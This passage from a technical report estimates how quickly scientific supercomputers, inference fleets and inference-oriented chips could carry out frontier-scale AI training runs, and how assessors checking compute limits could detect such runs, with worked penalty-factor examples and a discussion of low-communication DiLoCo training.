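A second calculation uses the training totals. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, gives 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours, which implies 32% utilization. This agrees with the first calculation, but both may depend on the same speed measurement, because processing 15 trillion tokens at 723 tokens per second per GPU takes 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the reported total.

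Meta reported 38 to 43% utilization when training Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, which have the same peak speed as the chips in Alps. Dividing that range by Alps's 31% gives a penalty factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.4.

That range leaves out lost time, because the 6 million GPU-hours don't include loading the model, failures, downtime or the slow early period. The Apertus team estimated that a realistic run with overheads would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once everything was set up. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which gives a utilisation of 21%. Llama's run spent a little over 90% of its time on useful training, so its utilisation including losses is about 34 to 39%. With losses counted for both, the penalty factor for Alps rises to between 1.6 and 1.8.

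An assessor should still lean towards the lower range, because the Apertus team was using the machine this way for the first time. But the comparison with Llama is also rough because Meta trained a model almost six times as large, on nodes of eight GPUs with 400 Gb/s each, and some of the difference may come from the software rather than the machine. The pipeline calculation gave a penalty of about 1.5 for a large mixture-of-experts model on four-GPU nodes, so a factor of 1.2 would probably be too optimistic for a frontier model on Alps.

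Singh and colleagues got similar results on Alps with different software, reaching 31% of peak on 1,024 GPUs, 27% on 4,096 and 23% on 6,144. Speeds varied noticeably between runs even when they had the whole machine to themselves, and they attributed this to network congestion or storage. Both teams reached about 30% on a few thousand GPUs, and the longer test series suggests a lower figure on more GPUs.

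### Aurora and Frontier

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has 127,488 "tiles", each half of an Intel GPU. Vooturi and colleagues trained two small models there on 4 trillion tokens each. The better one averaged 67.0 on standard tests, close to the 68.5 of a published model of the same design, so the software on Aurora trains correctly as well as quickly.

The runs with larger models were meant only to show that the layouts worked. The 220-billion-parameter run stopped after 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of the text that the small models received. Separate speed tests increased the number of tiles from 384 to 12,288, and each tile kept around 90% of its speed. Most of the loss occurred by about 1,500 tiles, and the speed per tile hardly changed after that. This is a good result for the network, but 12,288 tiles are a tenth of the machine, and scaling efficiency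 doesn't measure how fast each tile was at the start.

That speed was probably poor. With the team's own code for the expert layers and the optimizer, the 220-billion-parameter model trained 1.5 times as fast as with standard code. Sending every token to every tile in a group was also faster than sending each token only to the tiles that needed it, because Intel's communication library handled the wasteful pattern more efficiently. An inspector who tested Aurora with standard software would have underestimated its training speed by a third.

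Frontier, an AMD GPU machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the best-known example in 2023 and 2024 of a scientific supercomputer "training" a trillion-parameter model, although all of the tests ran for only tens of steps. Utilisation was 38% for a model with 22 billion parameters, 36% for one with 175 billion and 32% for one with 1 trillion. Weak scaling efficiency was 100% for the two larger models even though their utilisation was low, meaning that each processor stayed equally fast as the number of processors and the amount of work grew together.

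Several headlines nevertheless said that the team had trained a trillion-parameter model on a fraction of Frontier. In *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, Lockwood objects that the team did not end up with a trained model. The researchers ran some data through a very large model to measure speed, using known methods and mostly existing software. He also notes that they did not test storage, which was one of the main problems for Apertus.

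Lockwood still thinks the work matters. It showed that AMD chips and a Dragonfly network could train large models efficiently with software first written for NVIDIA, and without an extraordinary engineering effort. The last point needs qualifying, because most of the trouble in training Apertus came from faults that are unlikely to appear in a few dozen steps.

He also estimates that a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take all of Frontier about 146 days if every processor reached its peak speed, but he distrusts this estimate. At the measured 32% of peak, the run would take about 15 months.

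In later tests on Frontier, Singh and colleagues reached 36% of peak speed on 8,192 half-GPUs, 32% on 16,384 and 22% on 32,768. Extrapolating from short tests, they estimated that training on 2 trillion tokens would take 25.5 days on 8,192 half-GPUs for a model with 80 billion parameters, and 15 months for one with 640 billion. The 15-month figure implies only about 12% of peak. The paper reports a scaling efficiency of more than 90% for both models, but the larger one ran 11 times as fast on 16 times as many processors, an efficiency of about 70%.

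One slow default routine can greatly increase computing time. In the 320-billion-parameter model, one type of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of peak on Frontier, while the others reached 55%. After the software began timing three equivalent versions of each multiplication during the first batch and keeping the fastest, computing time per step fell from 30 seconds to 13.

Tests with small models can lead an assessor to overrate a supercomputer's network. In *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining*, Interrante-Grant, Varela-Rosa and colleagues (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter model on 256 GPUs at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Each pair of GPUs shared a 25 Gb/s link, yet training speed grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes. A 70-billion-parameter model would have 200 times as many gradients to send over the same links.

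### Other jobs on the same network

Most scientific supercomputers run many jobs at once, and the jobs compete for the network. Raffi and colleagues studied this in September 2026 on Alps, on Leonardo in Italy, on LUMI in Finland and on JUPITER in Germany, Europe's first exascale machine. They reserved parts of each machine, up to 2,400 GPUs on JUPITER, and ran more than 450 experiments. Some jobs ran alone, and others shared the network with mixtures of jobs chosen by the researchers or with whatever other users were running.

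The benchmark replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses, whose length is based on each chip's peak speed. On one LUMI node, an actual training program took about 2.5 times as long. Real chips therefore spend longer calculating between exchanges, so the benchmark probably overstates how much the network slows training.

Even so, layouts that combine several kinds of parallelism usually kept 80 to 95% of their speed per GPU, but on JUPITER this fell to around 75%. The expert layout did noticeably better there when the job stayed within 3 of the machine's 25 Dragonfly groups than when it was spread over 17. A suspected reason is that many simultaneous expert exchanges interfere with one another, but this was not tested separately.

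Placement had little effect on how speed grew with the number of GPUs when a job ran alone, but it mattered more when other jobs were running. On JUPITER, a 224-GPU job for a 70-billion-parameter model lost about 15% on average when its nodes were scattered over several groups, and about 5% when the scheduler placed them in blocks of four on the same switch. The worst case for a large job was on Leonardo, where an expert layout on about a thousand GPUs took 65% longer on average. The queue had spread that job over more than ten groups, and Leonardo's links are half as fast as JUPITER's. The same layout showed no such slowdown when spread over three groups or fewer.

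LUMI's combined layouts hardly slowed, probably because each node has eight half-GPUs and keeps more of the traffic inside the node. The slowdowns on Alps were also mostly small. The paper contains some extreme values, including an eight-GPU job on Leonardo that became 106 times slower. That job emulated a small model with very short steps, so a brief disturbance could greatly change its speed. An assessor should ignore such cases.

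An owner who has decided to train can avoid most of these losses by stopping other jobs or reserving whole groups, so the losses add little to the penalty factor.

### Whether size or design is the limit

These machines have slightly slower networks per chip than a training cluster. JUPITER, Alps and LUMI have 200 Gb/s per GPU, and Leonardo has 100. On JUPITER, a full group has 960 GPUs, which can send a total of 192 terabits per second. The group has 30 links of 400 Gb/s to each of the 24 other groups, or 288 terabits per second in all, which is enough for traffic spread evenly across the machine. The direct links to any single group carry only 12 terabits per second, a sixteenth of what the GPUs can send, so if a program sent everything to one neighbouring group, much of the traffic would have to pass through other groups.

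The next table applies the time formula to whole machines, using the 16-bit peak speeds and Apertus's utilisation of 31%. Frontier's peak is calculated from 75,264 half-GPUs at 191.5 TFLOP/s each.

| Machine | 16-bit peak | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 23,300 PFLOP/s | 16 days | 160 days | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Frontier | 14,400 PFLOP/s | 26 days | 260 days | 3.5 years | 7 years |
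| Alps | 10,644 PFLOP/s | 35 days | 350 days | 4.8 years | 10 years |
| LUMI | 4,562 PFLOP/s | 82 days | 2.2 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| Leonardo | 4,313 PFLOP/s | 87 days | 2.4 years | 12 years | 24 years |

Size is the limit for all five machines. If JUPITER reached 40% instead of 31%, it would still need 1.7 years for the reference run. To finish in 90 days at 31%, it would have to be about nine times as large, and a better network could not make up that difference.

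The 31% is uncertain for every machine except Alps. Leonardo's older A100 GPUs may do better, since Singh and colleagues reached 49% on 4,096 A100s on the American machine Perlmutter. At that rate Leonardo would take under 8 years. Frontier would take 5 years at the 22% measured on 32,768 half-GPUs. None of the runs and tests described here used a whole machine, and JUPITER's 23,000 GPUs are nearly six times as many as Apertus used, so it could well take longer than 2.2 years. These corrections can double or halve an estimate in the table, but they don't bring any machine close to 90 days, or even a year.

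All five machines could complete smaller runs, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, within three months. JUPITER could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. If an agreement sets its limit at either level, an assessor can't dismiss these machines as too small. Their design would do little to prevent such a run either, since the penalty factor is well under 2. Several science centres could also split one run among them, but they would have to rely on much slower long-distance links.

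### AI machines ordered since 2025

Newer scientific supercomputers can be far larger. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system for Argonne with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000. By the earlier calculation, Solstice would finish the reference run in 55 days at the best published speed, or in 145 days at about the speed of the Beam run.

The announcement gave the two systems a combined "AI performance" of 2,200 exaflops, or 20 PFLOP/s per GPU. The per-GPU figure is eight times the dense 16-bit peak of about 2.5 PFLOP/s because it is calculated for 4-bit numbers with sparsity.

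Solstice would be large enough and suitably designed to do a 2025 frontier training run. It would be a training cluster at a science laboratory, distinguished from a commercial one mainly by its declared purpose. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take its 100,000 GPUs about a year and a half, even at the higher speed. Whether Solstice counts as frontier-capable therefore depends on whether an agreement freezes the frontier or lets it keep growing.

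Oak Ridge's next large machine, Discovery, is due in 2028 and will use AMD's MI430X, a GPU for both science and AI. The original announcement did not give the number of GPUs. An assessor could ask for that number and the network bandwidth before the machine is built, while both are still easy to change.

Large Chinese machines are harder to assess because China's supercomputing centres did not submit their largest systems to the TOP500 for several years, and outsiders often don't know even how many chips they have. In 2022, a Chinese team reported that its software, BaGuaLu, trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over 1 EFLOP/s (10¹⁸ FLOP per second) on the newest Sunway supercomputer. At that speed, the reference run would take 16 years. This was again a demonstration of speed, on a machine designed before the current demand for AI, and it is little evidence of what Chinese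 centres have installed since.

Power consumption offers a rough check when the number of chips is secret. The reference run takes about 15,000 GB300s for a year, which would draw about 30 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each. A science centre with much less power could not finish the run in a year even with today's best GPUs, and one with less efficient chips would need considerably more. Future chips will lower this threshold, so the assessor has to recalculate it every year or two.

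### How visible the training was

Part of the team behind the open Apertus project used CSCS's computers to crawl the web, for example to check whether websites still allowed the use of their text. The centre's external connection can carry 400 Gb/s, and the crawling sent internet providers so many requests that it raised alarms about a possible denial-of-service attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, other scientists would also have lost access to outside services. CSCS has since changed its rules and monitoring.

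Tokenizing the full data set took only about 60 node-hours, far less than training, but the reading and writing put so much load on the shared storage that the centre's other users temporarily had trouble accessing their files. The tokens took up 63 TB.

A training run's use of computing time is easier to detect. Alps can move nodes between its platforms for AI, weather and other research. CSCS did this to give Apertus more GPUs when deadlines approached, and it also protected a minimum share for Apertus when other priorities filled most of the system. Staff had screens around their offices showing the run's progress. At a centre with hundreds of outside users, many people would notice if the GPUs were unavailable for months. The reference run would take up all of JUPITER for more than two years.

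An assessor can use this by comparing the centre's job records with its approved projects and their published results, and by asking users how long they waited for computing time. Web traffic is less dependable evidence, because the Apertus team got most of its text from existing archives and ordinary transfers. These checks work best at open centres. A military laboratory may have few outside users and publish little, so the assessor would have to rely mainly on its job records and would need some way to confirm that they are complete.

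## Assessing an inference fleet

Companies publish far less about the fleets that answer their users' requests than science centres publish about supercomputers. But an inspection can quickly establish the type of accelerator and the data rate between racks, and those two facts are enough to sort most inference fleets into three kinds:

- A training-grade fleet has the same GPUs and the same back-end network as a training cluster.
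- A thin-network fleet has the same GPUs, but much less bandwidth between racks.
- An inference-chip fleet uses accelerators that their maker designed for serving models.

One owner may have all three. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, from early 2025, estimates that DeepSeek and its parent fund shared about 50,000 NVIDIA GPUs of several types, some at different sites, for trading, inference, training and research. An assessor has to treat each group of chips separately.

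### Why serving a large model takes fast links

In early 2025 DeepSeek described how it serves its models V3 and R1, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces this description almost word for word. Each server node has eight H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) adds that the nodes are linked at 400 Gb/s, the usual speed for a training cluster.

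A prefill group, which processes prompts, has four nodes (32 GPUs), and a decode group, which generates answers, has 18 nodes (144 GPUs). Each group spreads the model's 256 experts, plus 32 spare copies, over all its GPUs, so a prefill GPU holds nine experts and a decode GPU holds two.

DeepSeek spreads the experts this widely for efficiency. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts, so each expert processes only one token in 32. GPUs multiply large tables of numbers much more efficiently than small ones, so the operator has to combine many requests to give each expert a large enough batch of tokens. A GPU with only two experts also reads less from its memory for each token, which shortens the wait for the next word.

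In exchange, the GPUs have to send each other a lot of data. DeepSeek sends each token's list of 7,168 numbers to the experts in 8-bit and returns the results in 16-bit, which takes three bytes per number for the round trip. With eight experts in each of 58 layers, each token generates 8 × 58 × 7,168 × 3 bytes of traffic, or about 10 MB. A prefill GPU processes about 4,000 new tokens per second and a decode GPU about 1,850, so prefill generates up to 40 GB per second and decode up to 18 GB, before any savings from keeping experts in the same node. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million GPU-hours, or roughly 1,540 tokens per second per GPU. If the backward pass sends as much as the forward pass, training generated up to 31 GB per second, less than the 48 GB calculated earlier for a faster GPU that uses 16-bit numbers throughout. Prefill therefore loads the network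 more heavily than training did, while decode loads it a little over half as heavily as training.

At 100 Gb/s per GPU, the links could carry traffic for only about 1,250 tokens per second. Decoding would slow by a third and prefill by more than two thirds, unless DeepSeek found a better layout.

DeepSeek also hides network delay the way training software does. It splits requests into two halves, and while the GPUs process one half, the network carries data for the other. A team that can do this for serving already has much of the skill it needs for training.

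Outsiders have reproduced the design. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), the team behind the open-source program SGLang ran the model on 12 rented nodes of eight H100s. With 2,000-token prompts, each node processed 52,300 prompt tokens or generated 22,300 answer tokens per second. DeepSeek's own nodes generated about 14,800 answer tokens per second, but they were serving real users, whose requests vary in length.

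The stored context that moves from prefill to decode adds a second kind of traffic. DeepSeek-V3 compresses it to about 70 KB per token, so a 5,000-token conversation takes up 350 MB, which a 25 Gb/s link carries in about a tenth of a second. Llama 3.1 405B compresses less and stores roughly seven times as much per token, so the same conversation would take nearly a second.

Even so, moving a token's context takes less than a hundredth as much data as the expert exchange. If each rack holds a whole model, the owner can keep the expert exchange inside the rack and connect the racks with modest links. The requests themselves add little traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU node serving DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 MB per second for the tokens going in and out. An owner with small nodes therefore has a reason to install a training-grade network, but a lower-bandwidth one makes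 commercial sense for large racks.

### Lending idle servers to training

DeepSeek uses all its serving nodes during the daytime peak and moves some of them to research and training at night. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, serving used 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average. The peak equals 2,224 GPUs, more than the 2,048 on which Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek trained V3.

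The published figures are consistent with each other. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 226.75 nodes cost $87,072 a day, matching DeepSeek's total. Dividing the day's tokens by the throughput per node gives about 95 nodes for prompts and 131 for answers, which together are close to the 226.75 reported. However, all of these numbers come from DeepSeek and cover a single day.

The difference between peak and average is about 51 nodes, or 18% of the peak. That leaves about 9,800 GPU-hours a day for other work. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, those GPU-hours would add up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a year. This is slightly more than Beam's pretraining took, but only 1% of the reference run.

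Schedulers can automate the lending. *Aryl* (2022) describes one for a company with separate inference and training clusters. The inference side decides how many idle servers to lend and when to reclaim them. Reclaiming a server interrupts every training job on it. To limit the disruption, Aryl tries to put elastic jobs, which can continue with fewer or more GPUs, on the borrowed servers and keep other jobs on the training cluster.

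A large pretraining run can be partly elastic, because data parallelism uses many copies of the model, and the owner can add copies at night and remove them in the morning. The 51 nodes that DeepSeek lends on average would hold the training state of three copies of V3. The timing is also predictable. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to a set of hosted models were lowest at 6 to 8 in the morning and highest at 3 to 4 in the afternoon. The software can save a checkpoint before the servers go back, so each night the run loses only the time it takes to start. If starting takes 33 minutes, as it did for Solar Open, that is 7% of an eight-hour night.

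Idle capacity varies a lot between fleets. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructs the power use of a fleet of 155,410 GPUs running mixed AI workloads. Jobs held almost all of the GPUs, and power varied by only about 6% within a day. A fleet this full has little spare capacity for training, although power is an imperfect measure of idleness because a server waiting for requests still draws some.

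Idle periods can also last for months. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) tracks one provider's traffic. Apart from daily and weekly cycles, demand grew until late summer 2025 and then fell into early 2026. A company that had bought enough chips to meet peak demand could have used some of them for training all winter without turning users away.

An assessor should therefore ask for a year of hourly load data and count chips more than once. The fleet in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* used 39% more power at the end of six months than at the beginning.

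### A training-grade fleet, worked through

Suppose a state declares an inference site with 14,400 GB300s in 200 racks, where each GPU has a 400 Gb/s link for traffic between racks. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, the site draws about 29 megawatts. The test model has 2 trillion parameters and uses 130 billion of them per token, the same as the largest model that Fan and colleagues tested. Its training state needs only two of the 200 racks, so memory causes no penalty.

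The network causes none either, unless its upper layers are oversubscribed, because the racks and links are the same as in a training cluster.

That leaves failures and storage. A checkpoint of this model takes up 24 TB. If a failure stops the run every three hours and a restart takes ten minutes, the result depends mainly on how fast the storage can write:

| Storage speed | Time per checkpoint | Useful training time | Factor compared with a cluster at 95% |
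|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB/s | 10 min | 61% | 1.6 |
| 400 GB/s | 1 min | 84% | 1.1 |
| 2,000 GB/s | 12 s | 90% | 1.1 |

A competent owner can write checkpoints in the background, so the worst row is unlikely for them. Some serving fleets also have excellent storage already. The file system in DeepSeek's *open-infra-index* handles training data, checkpoints and stored conversation contexts, and a group of 180 storage nodes read 6.6 TiB (about 7 TB) per second.

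Adding a few percent for servers that have never run a synchronized job together brings this fleet's penalty factor to about 1.2. The fleet is therefore equivalent to about 12,000 GPUs in a training cluster. At 1,000 TFLOP/s each, these GPUs would finish the reference run in 16 months and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months.

Storage has the largest effect on the penalty factor, but it affects the final estimate less than the useful speed per chip does. A team that reaches only 500 TFLOP/s per chip needs twice as long as a team with the same storage that reaches 1,000 TFLOP/s.

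### A thin-network fleet, worked through

If the same 200 racks trained the same model with 25 Gb/s per GPU between racks, each rack would hold half a copy of the model and send about 4 TB of gradients per step, or 56 GB per GPU. Sending them would take 18 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds at 400 Gb/s. With a batch of 32 million tokens, the chips compute for only 1.7 seconds per step, so they would be idle most of the time.

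The owner can respond by enlarging the batch. If computing and exchange overlap fully, the best batch size makes them take equally long. That is about 330 million tokens at 25 Gb/s, 82 million at 100 Gb/s and 21 million at 400 Gb/s. The number of extra tokens needed depends on the critical batch size. The table applies the 2018 formula to three guesses for it and shows the penalty compared with the 400 Gb/s cluster.

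| Critical batch size | Penalty at 100 Gb/s | Penalty at 25 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million tokens | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 million tokens | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 300 million tokens | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The middle guess of 25 Gb/s gives a factor of 3.6. Multiplying by the 1.2 for failures, storage and the untested servers gives about 4.3. The 14,400 GPUs are therefore equivalent to about 3,300 in a training cluster and would need nearly five years for the reference run. At 100 Gb/s, the combined factor is about 1.8 and the run takes two years.

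The critical batch size affects the result most. Going from the lowest to the highest guess changes the penalty at 25 Gb/s by a factor of 3.5. Bandwidth has a similar effect but is much easier to measure. Overlapping computation with communication hardly matters here. If the chips on both clusters had to stop computing during every exchange, and the owner chose the best batch size for that case, the middle estimate of the penalty would rise only from 3.6 to 3.7.

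The penalty also depends on how many racks are used. With 100 racks instead of 200, each rack computes more of the batch and fewer tokens are wasted, so half the fleet would finish the run only about 23% later than the whole fleet. Applying a penalty calculated for a small part of a thin-network fleet to the whole fleet would therefore overestimate its capacity.

This assumes that the copies of the model synchronise at every step. Synchronising less often would lower the penalty but could make the model worse.

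### Chips designed for inference

An accelerator marketed for inference may lack something that training needs, or it may have everything needed but train more slowly. The table compares six chips, including Google's current training chip as a baseline.

The data in the TPU rows come from Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* and from Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026), except for the TPU 8i link speed, which comes from SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. The Maia row uses Dighe and Levin's *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (2026), with speeds from Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026). The rows for NVIDIA's H20 and Groq's first chip use published specifications.

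| Chip | Memory | Number formats and peak speed | Links between chips | Software for training | What training would lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e (Google) | 16 GB HBM | 16-bit: 197 TFLOP/s; 8-bit integers: twice that | Pods of 256 in a flat torus; 25 Gb/s per chip outside | Yes | Nothing, but memory is small |
| TPU 8t (Google, for training) | 216 GB HBM, 128 MB on chip | 4-bit: 12,600 TFLOP/s | Pods of 9,600 in a torus | Yes | Nothing |
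| TPU 8i (Google, for inference) | 288 GB HBM, 384 MB on chip | 4-bit: 10,100 TFLOP/s | Pods of up to 1,152; 19.2 Tb/s per chip | Same as TPU 8t | Nothing known, but pods are smaller |
| H20 (NVIDIA) | 96 GB HBM | 16-bit: about 150 TFLOP/s | 900 GB/s inside a node of eight | NVIDIA's usual software | Nothing, but it is slow |
| Maia 200 (Microsoft) | 216 GB HBM, 272 MB on chip | 8-bit: 5,072 TFLOP/s; 16-bit: 1,268, on a separate unit | 1.4 TB/s each way, up to 6,144 chips | Tools built for inference | Tested training software, fast 16-bit arithmetic |
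| Groq's first chip | 230 MB on chip, no HBM | 16-bit: about 190 TFLOP/s | Direct links | Compiler for inference | Memory and software |

TPU v5e is a serving chip that Google Cloud describes as a combined training and inference product. In November 2023, *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job* (Anantharaman, 2023) reported a job on 50,944 of these chips in 199 pods, which Google said was the largest publicly disclosed language-model training job at the time. Using 8-bit integers, the chips together performed 5.32 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 27% of their 8-bit peak. At that speed, the reference run would take three years.

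This speed test used a batch of 417 million tokens and didn't produce a finished model. The network would probably have been fast enough for a normal batch too. For Google's largest test model, with 128 billion parameters, a batch of 16 million tokens takes about 2.3 seconds to compute, and the gradient exchange between pods takes about 0.6 seconds. The links outside the pod have low bandwidth, but they also have less data to carry per second, because each chip has only a fifth of the 16-bit speed of an H100 and produces results more slowly.

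Storage caused more trouble. By default, every pod loaded its own copy of a 1.5 TB checkpoint, which would have taken about 40 minutes for all 199 pods. Google's engineers changed the software so that one pod loads the checkpoint and passes it on to the others, which should take 16 seconds.

TPU v5e's small memory limits its use for larger models. A pod has about 4 TB, enough for the training state of about 250 billion parameters, so each copy of a 671-billion-parameter model would have to span at least three pods. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* lists about six times as much memory per chip for that generation's training version. Trillium, the successor to TPU v5e, closed much of the gap with the v5p. XPU.pub, a site that analyses processors, reported that Trillium trained GPT-3 8% faster than the v5p in an industry benchmark with 2,048 chips.

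Google's two 2026 chips run the same programs, and Gupta and Mugazambi, who work at Google, write that both support the full AI lifecycle. They add that Google also optimised the TPU 8i for post-training, the stage after pretraining. But the division between training and inference chips looks sharper in this generation, and SemiAnalysis calls the 8i inference-only.

The 8i's network may even suit some kinds of training better than a torus. Data crosses a pod of 1,024 chips in at most seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus, which helps with mixture-of-experts models, where every chip sends tokens to experts on many other chips. Google's published comparison omits the 8i's 16-bit speed and its bandwidth outside the pod, so an assessor would have to ask for both numbers or measure them. For the training chip, XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* lists a bandwidth of 400 Gb/s outside the pod.

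The H20 has the features needed for training, but it does arithmetic slowly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that the H200, whose peak speed equals the H100's, has more than six times the H20's processing power. Yet IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Both can be true because generating text depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. Training depends much more on arithmetic.

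A fleet of 20,000 H20s has about the training capacity of 3,000 H100s. Finishing the reference run in a year would take around 270,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that NVIDIA had made over a million H20s in nine months.

Hardware does rule out training when a fleet's chips have only a small on-chip memory. Groq's first chip has 230 MB and no high-bandwidth memory. Serving a model with 671 billion parameters at one byte each takes about 2,900 of these chips. Holding the training state would take about 47,000, with no room left for intermediate results. A fleet of a few thousand can't do the run at all, so no finite penalty factor applies. This limit doesn't rule out every processor that computes from on-chip memory. Cerebras, another American company, has trained models on wafer-sized processors with 44 GB of on-chip memory by keeping the weights in a separate memory system.

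Software can be the bigger obstacle even when the chip has enough speed and memory. *DeepSeek V3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* quotes a 2025 Financial Times report that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. DeepSeek then trained on NVIDIA chips and kept Huawei's for inference. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and Huawei has had time to improve its software since.

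### An inference-chip fleet, worked through

Microsoft's Maia 200 is the hardest of these chips to judge, so the example here is a hypothetical fleet of 6,144 of them in one fully connected group. Nobody has published results from a Maia training cluster, so this section compares the fleet with the same number of GB300s, which have nearly the same 8-bit peak, about 5,000 TFLOP/s per chip.

The network adds no penalty. Dighe and Levin say it is sized for the moderate synchronisation that inference needs and avoids the cost of a training-class network. It is still very fast. Each chip can send 1.4 TB per second, shared between the direct links to its three nearest neighbours and the switches that reach the rest of the group, as Lockwood also notes in *Maia 200*. A tenth of that would still be almost three times what a GPU has on a typical training network. The whole fleet fits into one group,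 so the gradients never have to leave it. Microsoft designed the chip to work without an additional network, so an owner with several groups would have to add one to join them.

Maia's main matrix unit handles only 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. This is only a partial barrier to training, because DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit matrix multiplications. But DeepSeek kept the core of the attention calculation in 16-bit, which Maia has to run on a separate, slower unit. If a fifth of the arithmetic is in 16-bit, a Maia chip takes about 1.3 times as long as a GB300. If 8-bit training didn't work on Maia and all the arithmetic had to run on the slower unit, the chip would take at least 3.3 times as long.

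Low 16-bit speed alone doesn't show that a chip is unsuitable for training. Signal65 lists 671 TFLOP/s for Amazon's Trainium3, about half of Maia's figure, yet Amazon sells it for training.

Software is the largest unknown. Microsoft offers PyTorch support, a compiler and libraries of fast routines, all for running finished models, so a training team would have to write and test the backward pass, the optimizer and the gradient exchange. On Aurora, the team's own code for parts of the model ran 1.5 times as fast as standard code, and on Frontier a single bad routine more than doubled the computing time. A software slowdown of 2 times is therefore a reasonable guess for a first attempt on Maia. Multiplying this by 1.3 for the number formats and 1.15 for failures and storage gives a total penalty factor of about 3.

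At that factor, the 6,144 chips are equivalent to about 2,000 GB300s in a training cluster. They would need almost eight years for the reference run, but could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under two months. If the software became as good as NVIDIA's, the factor would fall to about 1.5 and the reference run would take four years. The estimate depends most on software, which an owner can improve without changing anything an inspector could see. The assessor should therefore use the lower factor when setting a limit that has to hold for several years.

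## Training over slow links, and training that resembles inference

The thin-network fleet did badly in its worked example because all copies of the model had to combine their gradients at every training step. Developers can now let groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining results, which cuts traffic by a factor of a hundred or more. They also use a growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning, in which chips generate text much of the time, as they do when serving users. An assessor who considers only standard pretraining will therefore rate some clusters too low.

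### Training apart and averaging the changes

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). The owner divides the chips into groups, each with a complete copy of the model. Each group trains on its own share of the text for H steps, often 30 to 500, without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes in their weights since the start of the round. A second optimizer, which also takes earlier rounds into account, applies the average to the shared weights, and all groups start the next round from the updated weights.

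The changes contain as much data as the gradients, so the standard synchronisation formula gives the traffic for each exchange. Exchanging every H steps instead of every step cuts average traffic by a factor of H. If eight groups train the 671-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers with standard synchronisation, each group sends 2.35 TB per step, or 1.9 Tb/s if a step takes 10 seconds. Exchanging every 100 steps reduces the average to 19 Gb/s for the whole group, and also sending 4-bit numbers reduces it to under 5 Gb/s.

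These are averages. In the original method, a group sends its whole update at the end of a round, and its chips wait for the reply. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of the wait. In their method, groups exchange one slice of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send 4-bit numbers. For a model with 1 billion parameters, trained in two groups on 25 billion tokens, total traffic was 1.1 TB, compared with 441 TB for standard training. They estimate that the run would take 0.9 hours over a 1 Gb/s link instead of 109. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was about the same.

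The method appears to depend on several parts working together. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reimplemented only the part that lets training continue during an exchange, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With an overlap of five steps, training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings from the 2025 paper. Exchanging the model in slices, which this version left out, apparently keeps training stable.

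For large models, the evidence on bandwidth comes mainly from simulation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 671-billion-parameter model with 20-second steps. To spend half its time computing, a site needs 324 Gb/s of bandwidth with standard synchronisation, 49 Gb/s if the sites synchronise every 10 steps, 4.3 Gb/s if every 100 steps and 1.7 Gb/s if every 300.

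### What more groups cost

When groups train separately, their copies of the model drift apart because each group trains on different text. Averaging their changes then gives a less efficient update than the one they would have calculated together. The drift tends to grow with the number of steps between exchanges and with the number of groups.

The 2023 experiments showed both effects. Eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged changes every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was 15.02. Standard training on the same amount of text, with a batch eight times the usual size, did slightly worse at 15.30. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But increasing the number of groups from 8 to 64 took eight times as much text and computing and lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96, so most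 of the added work was wasted. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), a replication at the same model size, also found that extra groups didn't speed up the early part of training as data parallelism would.

Charles and colleagues measured the drop in quality more systematically, using the same total amount of text regardless of the number of groups. The table shows how much higher the loss was than in standard training. The last column converts the gap into extra training arithmetic.

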